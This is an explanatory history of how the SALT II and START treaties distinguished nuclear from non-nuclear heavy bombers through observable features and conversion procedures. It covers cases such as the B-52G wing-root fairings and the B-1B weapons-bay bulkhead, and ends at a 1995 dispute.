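# Functionally Related Observable Differences and the Conversion of Heavy Bombers

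## Why treaties needed to tell one bomber from another

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature of an aircraft that shows whether it can perform a given military mission. The phrase comes from SALT II, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Some of their bombers that could deliver these weapons were nearly identical to aircraft that could not, so the limits meant little unless each side could tell the other's aircraft apart. START I (1991) and New START (2010) kept the idea but used the word "distinguishable", and they let inspectors look at the aircraft up close.

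These treaties limited intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. A heavy bomber is a long-range bomber of a type that the treaty counts, and the definition differs slightly between treaties. SALT II listed the types then current, which were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*, START I instead counted a bomber type if its range exceeded 8,000 km or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is a winged, self-propelled missile released from an aircraft, and "long-range" here means more than 600 km.

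Missiles were easier for the negotiators to deal with than bombers because nobody had to tell nuclear warheads from conventional ones. New START allowed the United States to put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles but still counted them against the nuclear limit, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The New START Treaty* (2022). Under the same rule for bombers, a large number of aircraft that the US Air Force wanted for conventional wars would have counted against the nuclear limits.

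### One airframe, two kinds of weapon

A B-52 has dual capability: it can drop conventional bombs on one mission and, with the right fittings, carry nuclear weapons on another. Very little of its nuclear capability lies in the airframe. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes*, a 2017 Military.com report, cites Master Sgt. Brian Hudson, an avionics manager at the US command that runs the bombers, on how the Air Force removed the B-1's nuclear role. Crews modified the hard points, where weapons attach to the outside of the aircraft, so that nuclear pylons (the external mounts that carry the weapons) could never be reattached. Inside the weapons bays, they cut and removed the wire bundles that armed the weapons. Then they destroyed the pylons. The B-1 continued to fly with conventional bombs after these changes.

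A bomber also needs nuclear certification, the formal clearance to carry nuclear weapons. Certification consists of records and approvals, so photographs of the aircraft cannot show it. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that when the US Congress authorised the Air Force to restore the nuclear role of some B-52s, it set a deadline for starting the work that leads to certification.

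So the capability sits in bays, mounts, wiring and paperwork, but what a treaty can practically count is aircraft. Under START I, in the text of NTI's *START I Treaty* (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit), each deployed heavy bomber took up one place under a ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers. It also drew a fixed number of warheads from an allowance of 6,000, and that number had only a loose connection with what the aircraft could lift:

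- An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20 of the missiles. This held for the first 150 such aircraft; any beyond that counted at the number of missiles for which they were actually equipped.
- A Soviet bomber of the same kind counted as eight, for the first 180 aircraft, and could carry up to 16.
- A bomber with only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, although it could carry 16 or more of them, by the Congressional Research Service's figures.

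New START dropped these gradations and counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the parties needed an arbitrary number. A low number also made strategic sense because bombers take hours to arrive and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Inside Defense's *START Compliance* quotes the rationale that bombers are not "fast-flying, first-strike weapons" and so count as stabilizing.

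If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, START I treated every bomber of that type as equipped for them, except those that lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from the rest. Grounding a bomber or unloading its weapons did not change how it was counted. Under New START, the United States had to count 39 out-of-service B-52Gs, an older model, as deployed heavy bombers until it disposed of them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2011. The B-1 lost its nuclear mission while START I was in force, but the Air Force had not put it through the treaty's conversion procedure, so each one continued to count as one delivery vehicle and one warhead until the treaty ended.

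### Why a state wants bombers that do not count

Scrapping a bomber removes it from the count, which may be acceptable for an old aircraft but is a serious loss for a useful one. The letter that sent START II (1993) to the US Senate, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, defends a clause allowing each side to move 100 bombers to a conventional role by citing the need to respond to conventional contingencies around the world. Removing a bomber from the count also made room for a missile under New START, which allowed 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers combined.

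A more self-interested motive was to keep bombers that would no longer count under the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Select B-52s Enter Denuclearization* reported that when the Air Force began converting 30 active B-52Hs in 2015, it also planned to convert 12 in desert storage to spare them from destruction under the treaty. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot quoted by Scappatura and Tanter, described the conversion of part of the fleet as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

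Converted bombers that one side keeps as a hedge are a risk to the other. A B-52H can carry 20 ALCMs, so 30 of them could carry 600. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a state rapidly adding weapons that it has kept outside the limits. Converted bombers are well suited to this because the expensive part, the aircraft, already exists and has trained crews. START I therefore restricted even the bombers that it did not count. Each side could keep no more than 75 non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers (the last category covers tankers, reconnaissance and jamming aircraft built on bomber airframes). Non-nuclear bombers had to be based separately from nuclear ones, and nuclear weapons for bombers had to stay at least 100 km from the non-nuclear bases, so a party that wanted to cheat would have had to move weapons as well as refit aircraft.

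### How one side checks the other

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own methods of monitoring from a distance, chiefly by satellite, without needing permission or prior arrangement. START I obliged each party not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them, though it let both sides keep weapons under environmental shelters. A satellite can record an aircraft's shape and size, whether it is in one piece, and, if the angle is right, what hangs under its wings, but it cannot see inside a closed weapons bay.

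In an on-site inspection, a team from one party visits the other's base and, escorted by the host, compares the aircraft on the ground with the data the host has declared. START I's definition of "distinguishable" covers functional and external differences that national technical means (NTM), such as satellites, can observe or, where the inspecting party thinks such observation may be inconclusive, differences visible during inspection.

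In an exhibition, the owner shows its aircraft to the other party's inspectors. Under START I, if any bomber of a type had test-launched a long-range nuclear ALCM, each side had to exhibit the different categories within that type and demonstrate that they were distinguishable. New START also used exhibitions for conversions. The owner showed the converted aircraft, and the parties recorded a distinguishing feature for inspectors to look for on later visits. Checking for a known feature makes later inspections much easier, but their reliability depends heavily on whether the feature was well chosen.

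A country could remove a bomber from the nuclear count by eliminating or converting it. START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* sets out both procedures. To eliminate a bomber, the owner had to cut up the airframe. The first cut severed the tail from the fuselage "at a location obviously not an assembly joint", because mechanics could reattach parts separated at a joint. The bomber stopped counting once the tail was severed. The owner then removed the wings by any method and cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had joined it. The owner had 60 days to finish the work, in view of satellites, and then had to leave the remains in the open for another 90 days or until an inspection had confirmed the result. New START required only one cut, either through the fuselage or to remove a wing or the tail.

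Conversion leaves the aircraft able to fly. To make a bomber non-nuclear under START I, the owner had to modify every nuclear weapons bay, and remove or modify the external attachment joints, including those for pylons, so that they could not carry nuclear arms. The bomber then went straight to a viewing site without flying. The other party had 20 days to inspect it. The bomber changed category after the inspection, or after the 20 days if no inspection took place.

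Destroying a bomber leaves much clearer evidence than converting one. A fuselage in pieces is visible in a satellite photograph and cannot return to service. A converted bomber looks much the same from orbit as it did before, and its new status depends on changes that are mostly small and partly internal. Nearly every dispute over bombers in the New START years concerned conversion.

### The treaties in order

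| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main limits for each side | How a nuclear heavy bomber counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never; both sides observed it until 1986 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981 | One unit; also within a sublimit of 1,320 if equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 attributed warheads | One unit; one, eight or ten warheads in most cases |
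| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | 3,000–3,500 warheads | At its actual number of nuclear weapons |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers including non-deployed ones; 1,550 deployed warheads | One unit; one warhead |

Neither country ratified SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both kept to its terms for some years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that START II would have ended the generous discount for bombers. That made it more valuable to be able to exclude bombers from the count. New START lapsed without a successor. The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S.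 Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

The table leaves out the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited strategic warheads but had no definitions or counting rules. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near bombers at their bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons, reasoning that none were on the aircraft. Without an agreed rule, the two parties could apply the same limit to bombers and get quite different numbers.

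### Four questions for every case

The cases differ in aircraft, treaty and decade, and the same four questions make them comparable:

1. Does the feature bear on the function?
2. Who can see it?
3. What would undoing it cost?
4. Would anyone notice the undoing?

The questions about function and visibility come from treaty language. SALT II's phrase contains both "functionally related" and "observable", and START I's definition of "distinguishable" repeats the pair. A difference can have one of these properties without the other. Under New START, a party that kept the chassis of an eliminated mobile missile launcher for other work had to paint the surfaces visible to satellites in a different colour or pattern from a working launcher. Paint is easy to see but has no effect on what a vehicle can do. The chassis had also lost its launching gear, but the paint was what made the change identifiable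 by satellite. The wiring removed from the B-1's bays matters a great deal to the weapon, but nobody outside the aircraft can see that it is gone. Visibility also comes in degrees. A satellite may pass over at any time, whereas inspectors come a limited number of times a year and an exhibition may happen only once.

The questions about cost and notice come from later disputes. START I forbade turning a non-nuclear bomber back into a nuclear one. Its protocol required changes that left the bays and joints "incapable" of carrying nuclear arms, but did not specify how hard those changes had to be to reverse. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, an early Russian commentary on START II from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, raises the "breakout potential" of heavy bombers and suggests an American statement that conversion would be "one-time and irreversible". In 2018 the Russian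 government objected to B-52H conversion steps that it saw as readily reversible, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. The US Air Force has since estimated that restoring about 30 of these aircraft would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each.

Low cost would matter less if the other side could count on catching the work in progress, which depends on how much access it still has. New START's inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired. Satellites kept flying during those years and could still have revealed a new fitting on the outside of a B-52H, but probably not new wiring inside a bay.

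## SALT II: the first rule and the aircraft it was written for

SALT II counted bombers by type. Once a type was on the treaty's list, every bomber of that type counted as a heavy bomber, even one that had not carried a weapon for years. This suited monitoring by satellite, because an analyst can easily recognise a B-52 in a photograph but will have trouble telling what it is used for. But the rule also covered aircraft that shared a bomber's airframe and did other work, such as refuelling. The FROD was a way to exclude such aircraft from the count.

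### The wording of the rule

The rule is in the notes to Article II(3), which defines heavy bombers. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed these notes, called agreed statements and common understandings, together with the treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists prints them under the articles they explain. Besides the four current types, Article II(3) covers future types that could do a heavy bomber's job as well or better, and any type equipped for cruise missiles or air-to-surface ballistic missiles (ASBMs), in either case with a range above 600 km. A type counts as a bomber if it was first built to carry bombs or missiles, so converting a bomber into a tanker did not by itself remove it from the count.

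The Fourth Agreed Statement sets out three claims that an owner could make about an aircraft of a counted type, and the kind of difference needed to support each one:

| Claim about the aircraft | Difference needed in general | Difference needed for a B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a heavy bomber at all | Functionally related | Functionally related |
| It is not equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km | Functionally related | Externally observable |
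| It is not equipped for ASBMs | Functionally related | Externally observable |

Under the First Common Understanding, a bomber could be exempted only if a visible feature, the FROD, indicated that it "cannot" perform the mission of a heavy bomber. Unloading the aircraft, reassigning it or promising not to use it was therefore not enough. Article II does not define that mission, however, so the parties could still argue about how much alteration was required.

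A FROD also had to be verifiable by national technical means. SALT II had no on-site inspections, so in practice the feature had to show up in a satellite photograph. The parties could take "cooperative measures" to make satellite verification easier, but the understanding does not list any.

The treaty allowed both sides to convert bombers inside a hangar. Article XV, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, bans deliberate concealment but exempts current construction, conversion and overhaul practices. Under Article VI, a bomber newly converted to carry long-range cruise missiles began to count as a cruise missile carrier when it left the building where the work took place, which was also when a satellite could first photograph the result.

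### Why existing bombers got an easier test

The treaty gives no reason for the concession in the table's last column, but an example shows its practical effect. Suppose the United States equips 100 B-52s with cruise missiles and leaves 400 as they are. The 400 need an exemption. Under the functional test, each of them would need a visible feature showing that it could not carry the missiles, so the Air Force would have to degrade 400 useful bombers to distinguish them from the other 100. Under the external test, it only has to make the two groups look different, which it can do by altering the 100 carriers while they are in the workshop being equipped with the missiles.

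This is much cheaper, but the evidence is weaker. If a crew plates over a bomb bay, the plate that a satellite photographs also stops the aircraft from dropping bombs, and removing it would remove the evidence too. A mark does not affect what the aircraft can do. It shows only that the owner has declared the aircraft a carrier, and the other side still needs another way to find out whether unmarked aircraft can carry the missiles.

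The negotiators also relied on external differences for other weapons, and in one case they added a safeguard. The rules on cruise missiles did not cover unarmed pilotless aircraft that were externally distinguishable from cruise missiles. But an unarmed drone and a cruise missile can have much in common, and a further understanding barred both parties from converting either into the other if the missile's range exceeded 600 km. There was no equivalent ban on converting bombers, so each side could convert as many as it liked within the limits, provided it counted them.

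### The Bison tankers

The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which Americans called the Bison, as tankers. The Second Common Understanding gave it six months from the treaty's entry into force to provide them with FRODs indicating that they could not perform the mission of a heavy bomber. Thirty-one was a large number for the Soviet side, which declared only 156 heavy bombers in the agreed data base for November 1978, against 574 for the United States. The Federation of American Scientists also reproduces the data base.

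The understanding left the choice of modification to the Soviet Union. The bomb bay would have been the obvious place for one, since a tanker does not need to drop anything, and permanently closing the bay would have been both visible and functional. Any dispute over whether the change was sufficient would have gone to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that worked out procedures and handled compliance complaints.

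The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, called it a "silent service" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought confidentiality had made the exchanges more candid, and noted that the executive branch informed several congressional committees of the results. Even a serious dispute about the tankers might have left little record that anyone outside those committees could see.

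The six-month period never began because the treaty never entered into force. It is unclear whether the Soviet air force modified the tankers anyway.

The later American accusations are about totals and do not single out the tankers. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, lists four Soviet violations of SALT II, including exceeding the combined limit on missile launchers and bombers. The Bisons are not on the list. *Soviet noncompliance*, a US government report, has two separate entries on another bomber, the Backfire, in its contents but no separate heading for the Bisons.

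The alleged excess was still small enough that the status of 31 tankers could have decided whether there was a violation at all. Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, reported that a secret National Security Council document put the Soviet total at 2,522 to 2,544, which was 18 to 40 over the limit of 2,504. That limit was the number of missiles and bombers the Soviet Union had when it signed, according to Senator Symms's *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* of November 1985, and it equals the sum of the Soviet entries in the 1978 data base. But this is a guess from the arithmetic, and Soviet forces had changed a good deal since 1978.

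It is also uncertain how openly Washington made the accusation before 1987. In November 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that the administration had not accused Moscow of deploying more weapons than the treaty allowed, which conflicts with Reagan's list four months later.

### The Tu-142: an exemption by name

The Tupolev-142 is an anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber. It would ordinarily have needed a FROD to avoid being counted. Under the Fifth Agreed Statement, however, the Tu-142 "in the configuration for anti-submarine warfare" was a different type of aircraft to which the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply, so the Soviet Union did not have to modify the aircraft.

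A functional test would have been awkward for the Tu-142, which the Americans called the Bear F. An aircraft that hunts submarines over the ocean needs long range and must carry and drop weapons, much as a bomber does. Senator James McClure, a critic of Soviet compliance, complained in the Congressional Record in February 1984 that two versions of the Tu-95 family, the Bear D and the Bear F, had working bomb bays. A working bay does not show that the Soviet Union used the aircraft as a nuclear bomber, but it could not serve as the visible proof, required of other aircraft under the Fourth Agreed Statement, that an aircraft was unable to perform a bomber's mission.

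The exemption covered the Tu-142's "current configuration", so the United States could object if the Soviet Union converted the aircraft to another role. It allowed the Soviet Union to improve them as anti-submarine aircraft, which would have made it harder to tell when a change of equipment became a change of role. Under the statement, the exemption would set no precedent for future types of heavy bomber. The Tu-142 stayed out of the count because the two sides agreed on its purpose, and the United States had to watch for changes without an agreed feature to look for.

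### Backfire

The two sides disagreed about whether the Backfire, a newer Soviet bomber, could do a heavy bomber's job as a type. They had agreed that the basic airframes of the Bison and the Tu-142 could, and had to sort out individual aircraft or versions. According to the official history kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the Backfire and cruise missiles were the two issues that held up the talks.

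Part of the difficulty was that a bomber's range depends on more than its airframe. A critical paper that the Heritage Foundation published in April 1978 gives the common definition of a heavy bomber as one with an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 km, but calls it "somewhat deceptive" because range depends on other things, including the payload. A Backfire with a light load and a tanker to refuel it in the air could reach targets that it could not reach with a heavy load and no tanker. An American analyst could not have told from the outside of the aircraft which flight the Soviet air force planned.

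American officials had considered several ways around this. The alternatives in an options paper in the Ford Library include to leave the Backfire out of the numerical limits but restrict it in other ways, to give it a separate limit of 300, or to count it in the overall total. Croker (2012), a US Air Force colonel, recounts in a case study written in 1979–80 that the United States eventually conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. In return, the Soviet Union gave assurances outside the treaty that it would not give the aircraft the ability to operate at intercontinental range and would build no more than 30 a year.

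These assurances covered things the United States could try to monitor, such as production and basing, but they did not settle the dispute. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the first commitment by sending Backfires to Arctic bases, which put them closer to North America without any change to the aircraft. He also accused it of having "evidently" exceeded the production quota by a small margin until 1984.

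### The B-52G and its wing-root fairings

The main trial of the external test involved an American bomber, the B-52G. From 1982 the Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with the AGM-86B, a nuclear ALCM with a range of more than 2,400 km, according to AirVectors, an enthusiasts' reference on military aircraft. Each bomber carried 12 missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. To identify these aircraft under SALT II, the Air Force fitted each with a pair of small fairings, called "strakelets", where the leading edges of the wings meet the fuselage.

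According to AirVectors, the strakelets were for recognition. An Air Force engineering document would be better evidence on whether they also affected how the aircraft flew. As fairings at the wing root, they played no part in releasing the missiles, which hung from pylons several metres away. Without them, the bomber could presumably still have launched all 12 missiles. The strakelets were therefore just an externally observable difference, which was enough only because the B-52 was one of the four current types.

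The pylons do bear on the function, but they can be removed, which is probably why they were not used as the distinguishing feature. A satellite that passed over while a carrier's pylons were in storage would have photographed what looked like an ordinary B-52G, whereas the strakelets changed the outline of the wing all the time.

Because the strakelets marked the aircraft that counted, the United States could have cheated by removing them from a declared carrier, but Soviet analysts could have noticed the unexplained drop in the number of carriers. It would have been more tempting to leave the declared carriers alone and secretly equip some unmarked B-52Gs as well. The strakelets offered no protection against this, because a Soviet analyst who saw a wing root without strakelets could conclude only that the United States had not declared that aircraft as a carrier, not that it was unable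 to carry the missiles.

The treaty's rule about types provided some protection. Unmarked B-52s stayed out of the cruise missile count only as long as they were distinguishable from the carriers. A single photograph of an unmarked B-52G with long-range missiles under its wings would have given the Soviet Union grounds to say that the distinction had failed and to demand that the United States count the whole type. That was a heavy penalty for a few extra carriers, but it depended on a satellite photographing one while it carried its missiles. The marks on the fuselage of the B-52H had the same weakness decades later.

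### What the mark was worth

Each cruise missile carrier counted toward both the overall total and the sublimit of 1,320, which also covered missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. The Ford Library's options paper had already suggested counting bombers with ALCMs alongside MIRVed missiles.

Within the 1,320, each side could have at most 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. A side with all 1,200 could still deploy 120 bombers equipped for cruise missiles, but it had to give up one launcher for each additional bomber.

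The 1978 data base shows how much the United States needed the distinction. The United States declared 550 land-based and 496 submarine-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs, a total of 1,046, which left 274 places for bombers. It also declared 574 heavy bombers, almost all of them B-52s. If equipping the first B-52 with cruise missiles had brought all of these bombers under the sublimit, the total would have been about 1,620, and the United States would have had to scrap about 300 bombers or missile launchers before it could deploy a single ALCM. Counting only the 98 B-52Gs marked with a pair of small fairings brings the total to 1,144, so the fairings made the American cruise missile programme compatible with the treaty.

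The Soviet Union had much less at stake. It declared 704 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and no bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, which left it 616 below the limit of 1,320. McClure alleged that it had put a long-range missile, the AS-3, on 100 Tu-95s. Even if this was true and the missile's range was long enough for the rule to apply, counting all 100 bombers would have raised the 1978 total to only 804.

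The sublimit counted each bomber once, whether it carried 12 missiles or 28. Article IV capped the average at 28 per carrier, more than twice the load of a B-52G. The Air Force later equipped the B-52H as well, which could carry eight more missiles than the B-52G by using a rotary launcher in its bomb bay. For a country near the limit, the B-52H was therefore a better use of a place under the sublimit.

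### The end of American observance

On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of the treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both sides observed the treaty without ratifying it, but it would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if ratified.

As more bombers arrived, the United States had to give up missiles to stay within the limit of 1,320. In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle a Poseidon submarine, which removed 16 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* presents this as an attempt to give the Soviet Union more time to correct its violations. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits, citing Soviet non-compliance as the main reason.

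The United States was still below the ceiling, so the decision had no practical effect until the next group of converted bombers was ready. In June the White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, said that the treaty "no longer exists" and that converting the 131st B-52 would break it, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. At a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission in July, American officials offered a looser form of restraint. The United States would not deploy more missile launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly. The Soviet Union responded negatively.

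The Air Force converted the bomber at its logistics centre in San Antonio and then sent it to Carswell Air Force Base in Fort Worth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With B-52 Conversion, U.S. Will Exceed SALT II Limits This Week*. Reagan dates its deployment to 28 November 1986. If the 131st carrier put the United States over the SALT II limit, the country must have had 1,190 launchers for missiles with MIRVs at the time. At least 33 of the carriers must have been B-52Hs, since only 98 B-52Gs received the cruise missile.

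So a single aircraft caused the breach, and newspapers could report in advance where it would come from and where it was going. Some senators objected that ending the limits would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. Dale Bumpers predicted that Congress would reverse the decision. One of his aides told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the treaty, and the United States 48.

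## The B-1B under START I: short weapons bays and covered pylon joints

Soviet analysts could identify the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles by their fairings, which played no part in carrying the missiles. For the B-1B, a newer American bomber, START I relied mainly on features that physically prevented the aircraft from carrying them. Its weapons bays were too short to hold the missiles, and covers closed the joints where the missile pylons would attach.

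Under START I, the short weapons bays and covered pylon joints separated nuclear bombers that carried only bombs and short-range missiles from those that could also carry long-range nuclear ALCMs. The B-1B was still a nuclear bomber, and its short bay could hold the B83, a nuclear bomb about 3.7 m long. The Air Force later removed the nuclear equipment from the whole fleet.

### Nine warheads per aircraft

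Under the treaty's limits, the two kinds of B-1B differed only in their warhead count. Article III of the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* counted a B-1B not equipped for long-range ALCMs as one warhead and a B-1B equipped for them normally as ten, so each bomber in the lower category counted for nine fewer warheads against the U.S. limit.

The Air Force bought 100 B-1Bs and lost a few in crashes. If all 100 had counted as cruise missile carriers, they would have used up 1,000 of the 6,000 permitted warheads instead of 100. The difference could have been larger, because the flat rate of ten warheads per bomber covered only the first 150 carriers, and B-52s would have taken many of those places. Each B-1B outside the 150 would have counted as the number of missiles it was equipped for, which could be as high as 20.

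The higher rate could have applied because the United States had tested long-range nuclear ALCMs on two B-1 test aircraft. Under the treaty's rule about types, those two could have put the rest of the fleet in the higher category unless the Soviet Union could distinguish the other aircraft from them. A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, describes the B-1 as the only existing type that had been tested with the missiles but never deployed with them. If a state had never flight-tested such a missile from a type, the treaty did not treat any bomber of that type as a carrier.

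The United States also kept the right to convert B-1Bs into cruise missile carriers. START I banned such conversions only for bombers that had previously been carriers, and the operational B-1Bs never had been. A converted B-1B would have counted as a carrier once it left the building where it was converted. The Soviet Union therefore needed to be confident that it would notice if the United States equipped B-1Bs for the missiles while still declaring one warhead each, but it did not need proof that a B-1B could never carry them.

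### What "distinguishable" required

START I's test was whether two items were "different on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences", in the words of the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*. The differences were to be checked by satellite first, and by inspection if that was not enough. The inspecting party decided when an inspection was needed, so the owner could not insist that a satellite photograph was enough.

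The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, another part of the American commentary, reads the definition as requiring a functional difference in every case, plus an external one if the functional difference is hidden inside the aircraft. This is stricter than SALT II, which would have let the United States distinguish B-1s with cruise missiles from B-1s without them by any externally observable difference, even one unrelated to the missiles.

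START I was more lenient than SALT II about visibility. According to the commentary, the external difference only had to be visible to inspectors. The owner did not have to make it large enough for a satellite to detect, or park the aircraft where a satellite could photograph it. SALT II could not have allowed this because it had no inspectors.

The owner also chose the features. The commentary finds an "implicit obligation" to choose meaningful ones, but this is an American reading, and the definition does not state this obligation. A party that thought the other's features were inadequate could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), where the parties discussed how the treaty was working.

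The two governments settled the question for the B-1B in advance. Linton Brooks and Yuri Nazarkin, who led the American and Soviet delegations, exchanged letters about the aircraft on 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed. The text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991). By agreeing to the letters, the Soviet Union accepted that the listed features were sufficient, though it could still dispute whether a particular aircraft had them.

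The United States had asked for a separate letter on the B-1 for reciprocity, because other letters dealt with Soviet systems. One of those concerned the Bear D, the maritime version of the Tupolev-95, which Senator McClure had alleged had a working bomb bay. In its letter, the Soviet Union stated that the Bear D has no bomb bays. It promised to exhibit one of the 37 aircraft and gave the United States the right to ask to see the other 36, so that American visitors could check.

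### The antenna

Annex G of the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, the database that the two sides exchanged, lists the B-1B's distinguishing features. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI* (2004) repeats them. One is that a B-1B without long-range ALCMs has no large vertical blade antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing.

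The antenna presumably belonged to the two test aircraft, since the United States had equipped no other B-1s for the missiles. It is the only listed feature on top of the aircraft, where a satellite might see it, although a thin upright blade is hard to see from directly overhead.

The antenna's absence is weak evidence, because if the antenna was there to support flight tests, the Air Force could have equipped an operational bomber for cruise missiles without one. The Brooks–Nazarkin letters do not mention the antenna and base the distinction on the bulkhead and the joints.

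### The bulkhead and the bay doors

The B-1B has three weapons bays in a row, with a movable bulkhead between the forward and intermediate bays. When the bulkhead is in its original position, all the bay doors are 4.56 m long. START I lists two American missiles as long-range nuclear ALCMs, the AGM-86B and the AGM-129. Each is about 6.3 m long and would need a bay about 1.7 m longer. The U.S. Department of State's *Other Requirements*, an annex on how to present data, asks for dimensions of this size only to the nearest 0.1 m, so a disagreement over measurement could not account for the difference.

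The doors of the forward and intermediate bays have a combined length of about 9.1 m. Ignoring the bulkhead's thickness, moving it by 1.74 m would create one bay of 6.3 m, just long enough for the missile, and another of about 2.8 m. In practice, the long bay would also need some clearance.

The long bay could then take a rotary launcher, a revolving rack that holds eight cruise missiles. Removing the bulkhead would not double the load, because two missiles end to end need 12.6 m, more than the length of the combined bay. The aft bay would stay too short because moving or removing this bulkhead would not lengthen it.

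The bulkhead is the functional difference, and the doors make it easier to check. The doors are on the underside of the aircraft, where a satellite cannot see them but an inspector can measure them. If the owner moved the bulkhead, doors of equal length would presumably no longer match the bays.

### The pylon joints

Short bays alone would have achieved little, because the B-1 could also carry cruise missiles externally. According to the commentary on the letters, its external joints left room for 14, in addition to the eight inside, for a total of 22. That was two more than START I allowed on any American bomber.

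The United States had never made pylons for two of the sets of joints, each of which would have held one missile. The letters excluded these two sets from the count as long as they stayed covered, even if the aircraft later became a cruise missile carrier. This lowered the maximum to 20.

Annex G lists five or seven covered joints on each side of the fuselage of a B-1B in the lower category. The covers had to be attached by "a process equivalent to welding", which the treaty did not define. One more joint on each side stayed open because mechanics lift the aircraft on jacks there. This exception was probably harmless, since the commentary describes pylons as attaching to sets of joints, and a single open joint on each side should not be enough to hold a pylon.

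While a cover is in place, no pylon can attach to the joint beneath it, so the cover is directly related to the aircraft's function. But only someone underneath the aircraft can check the cover, because it is small, painted and on the belly.

### Two weeks of work

In February 1991 an American Under Secretary of State told Soviet negotiators in Geneva that undoing these features, by moving the bulkhead and restoring the joints, would take about 11.5 to 13.5 days per aircraft. A facility that could work on ten bombers at a time would therefore have needed about four months for 100 of them. According to the commentary, the United States gave this estimate for information only, not as a commitment.

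To keep the work away from ordinary bases, the letters prohibited the special equipment for moving the bulkhead and the fixture for loading the missile pylons at bases for B-1Bs in the lower category. They also prohibited the pylons themselves and the rotary launchers for the missiles, except on visiting bombers that the United States had given notice of. Forklifts and other general equipment were allowed. The treaty itself required storage areas for long-range nuclear ALCMs to be at least 100 km from these bases.

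The commentary concludes that a B-1 would in effect have had to go to a depot, a major repair facility, and that observers would easily notice if many did. This is a reasonable argument for 50 bombers, but three could easily go unnoticed because aircraft also visit depots for ordinary maintenance.

The Under Secretary had said that a base could do the bulkhead work, although a depot probably would. The ban on special equipment was meant to prevent bases from doing it, and the United States gave the Soviet side photographs of the banned items. But the ban did not change the size threshold for inspections, so inspectors gained no new right to search small spaces for the banned items.

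The other side could inspect every operational B-1B between 45 and 165 days after the treaty entered into force, from 19 January to 19 May 1995. Test bombers were normally exempt from inspection, but the letters obliged the United States to exhibit a B-1 test aircraft equipped with the missiles, so the other side could compare it with the operational fleet.

### The dispute over replaced covers

By the end of 1995, the United States and Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's role in the treaty, disagreed about the B-1B. In December, the United States told the JCIC that it had made every deployed B-1B available for inspection and considered the issue resolved, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995). The statement does not describe Russia's complaint.

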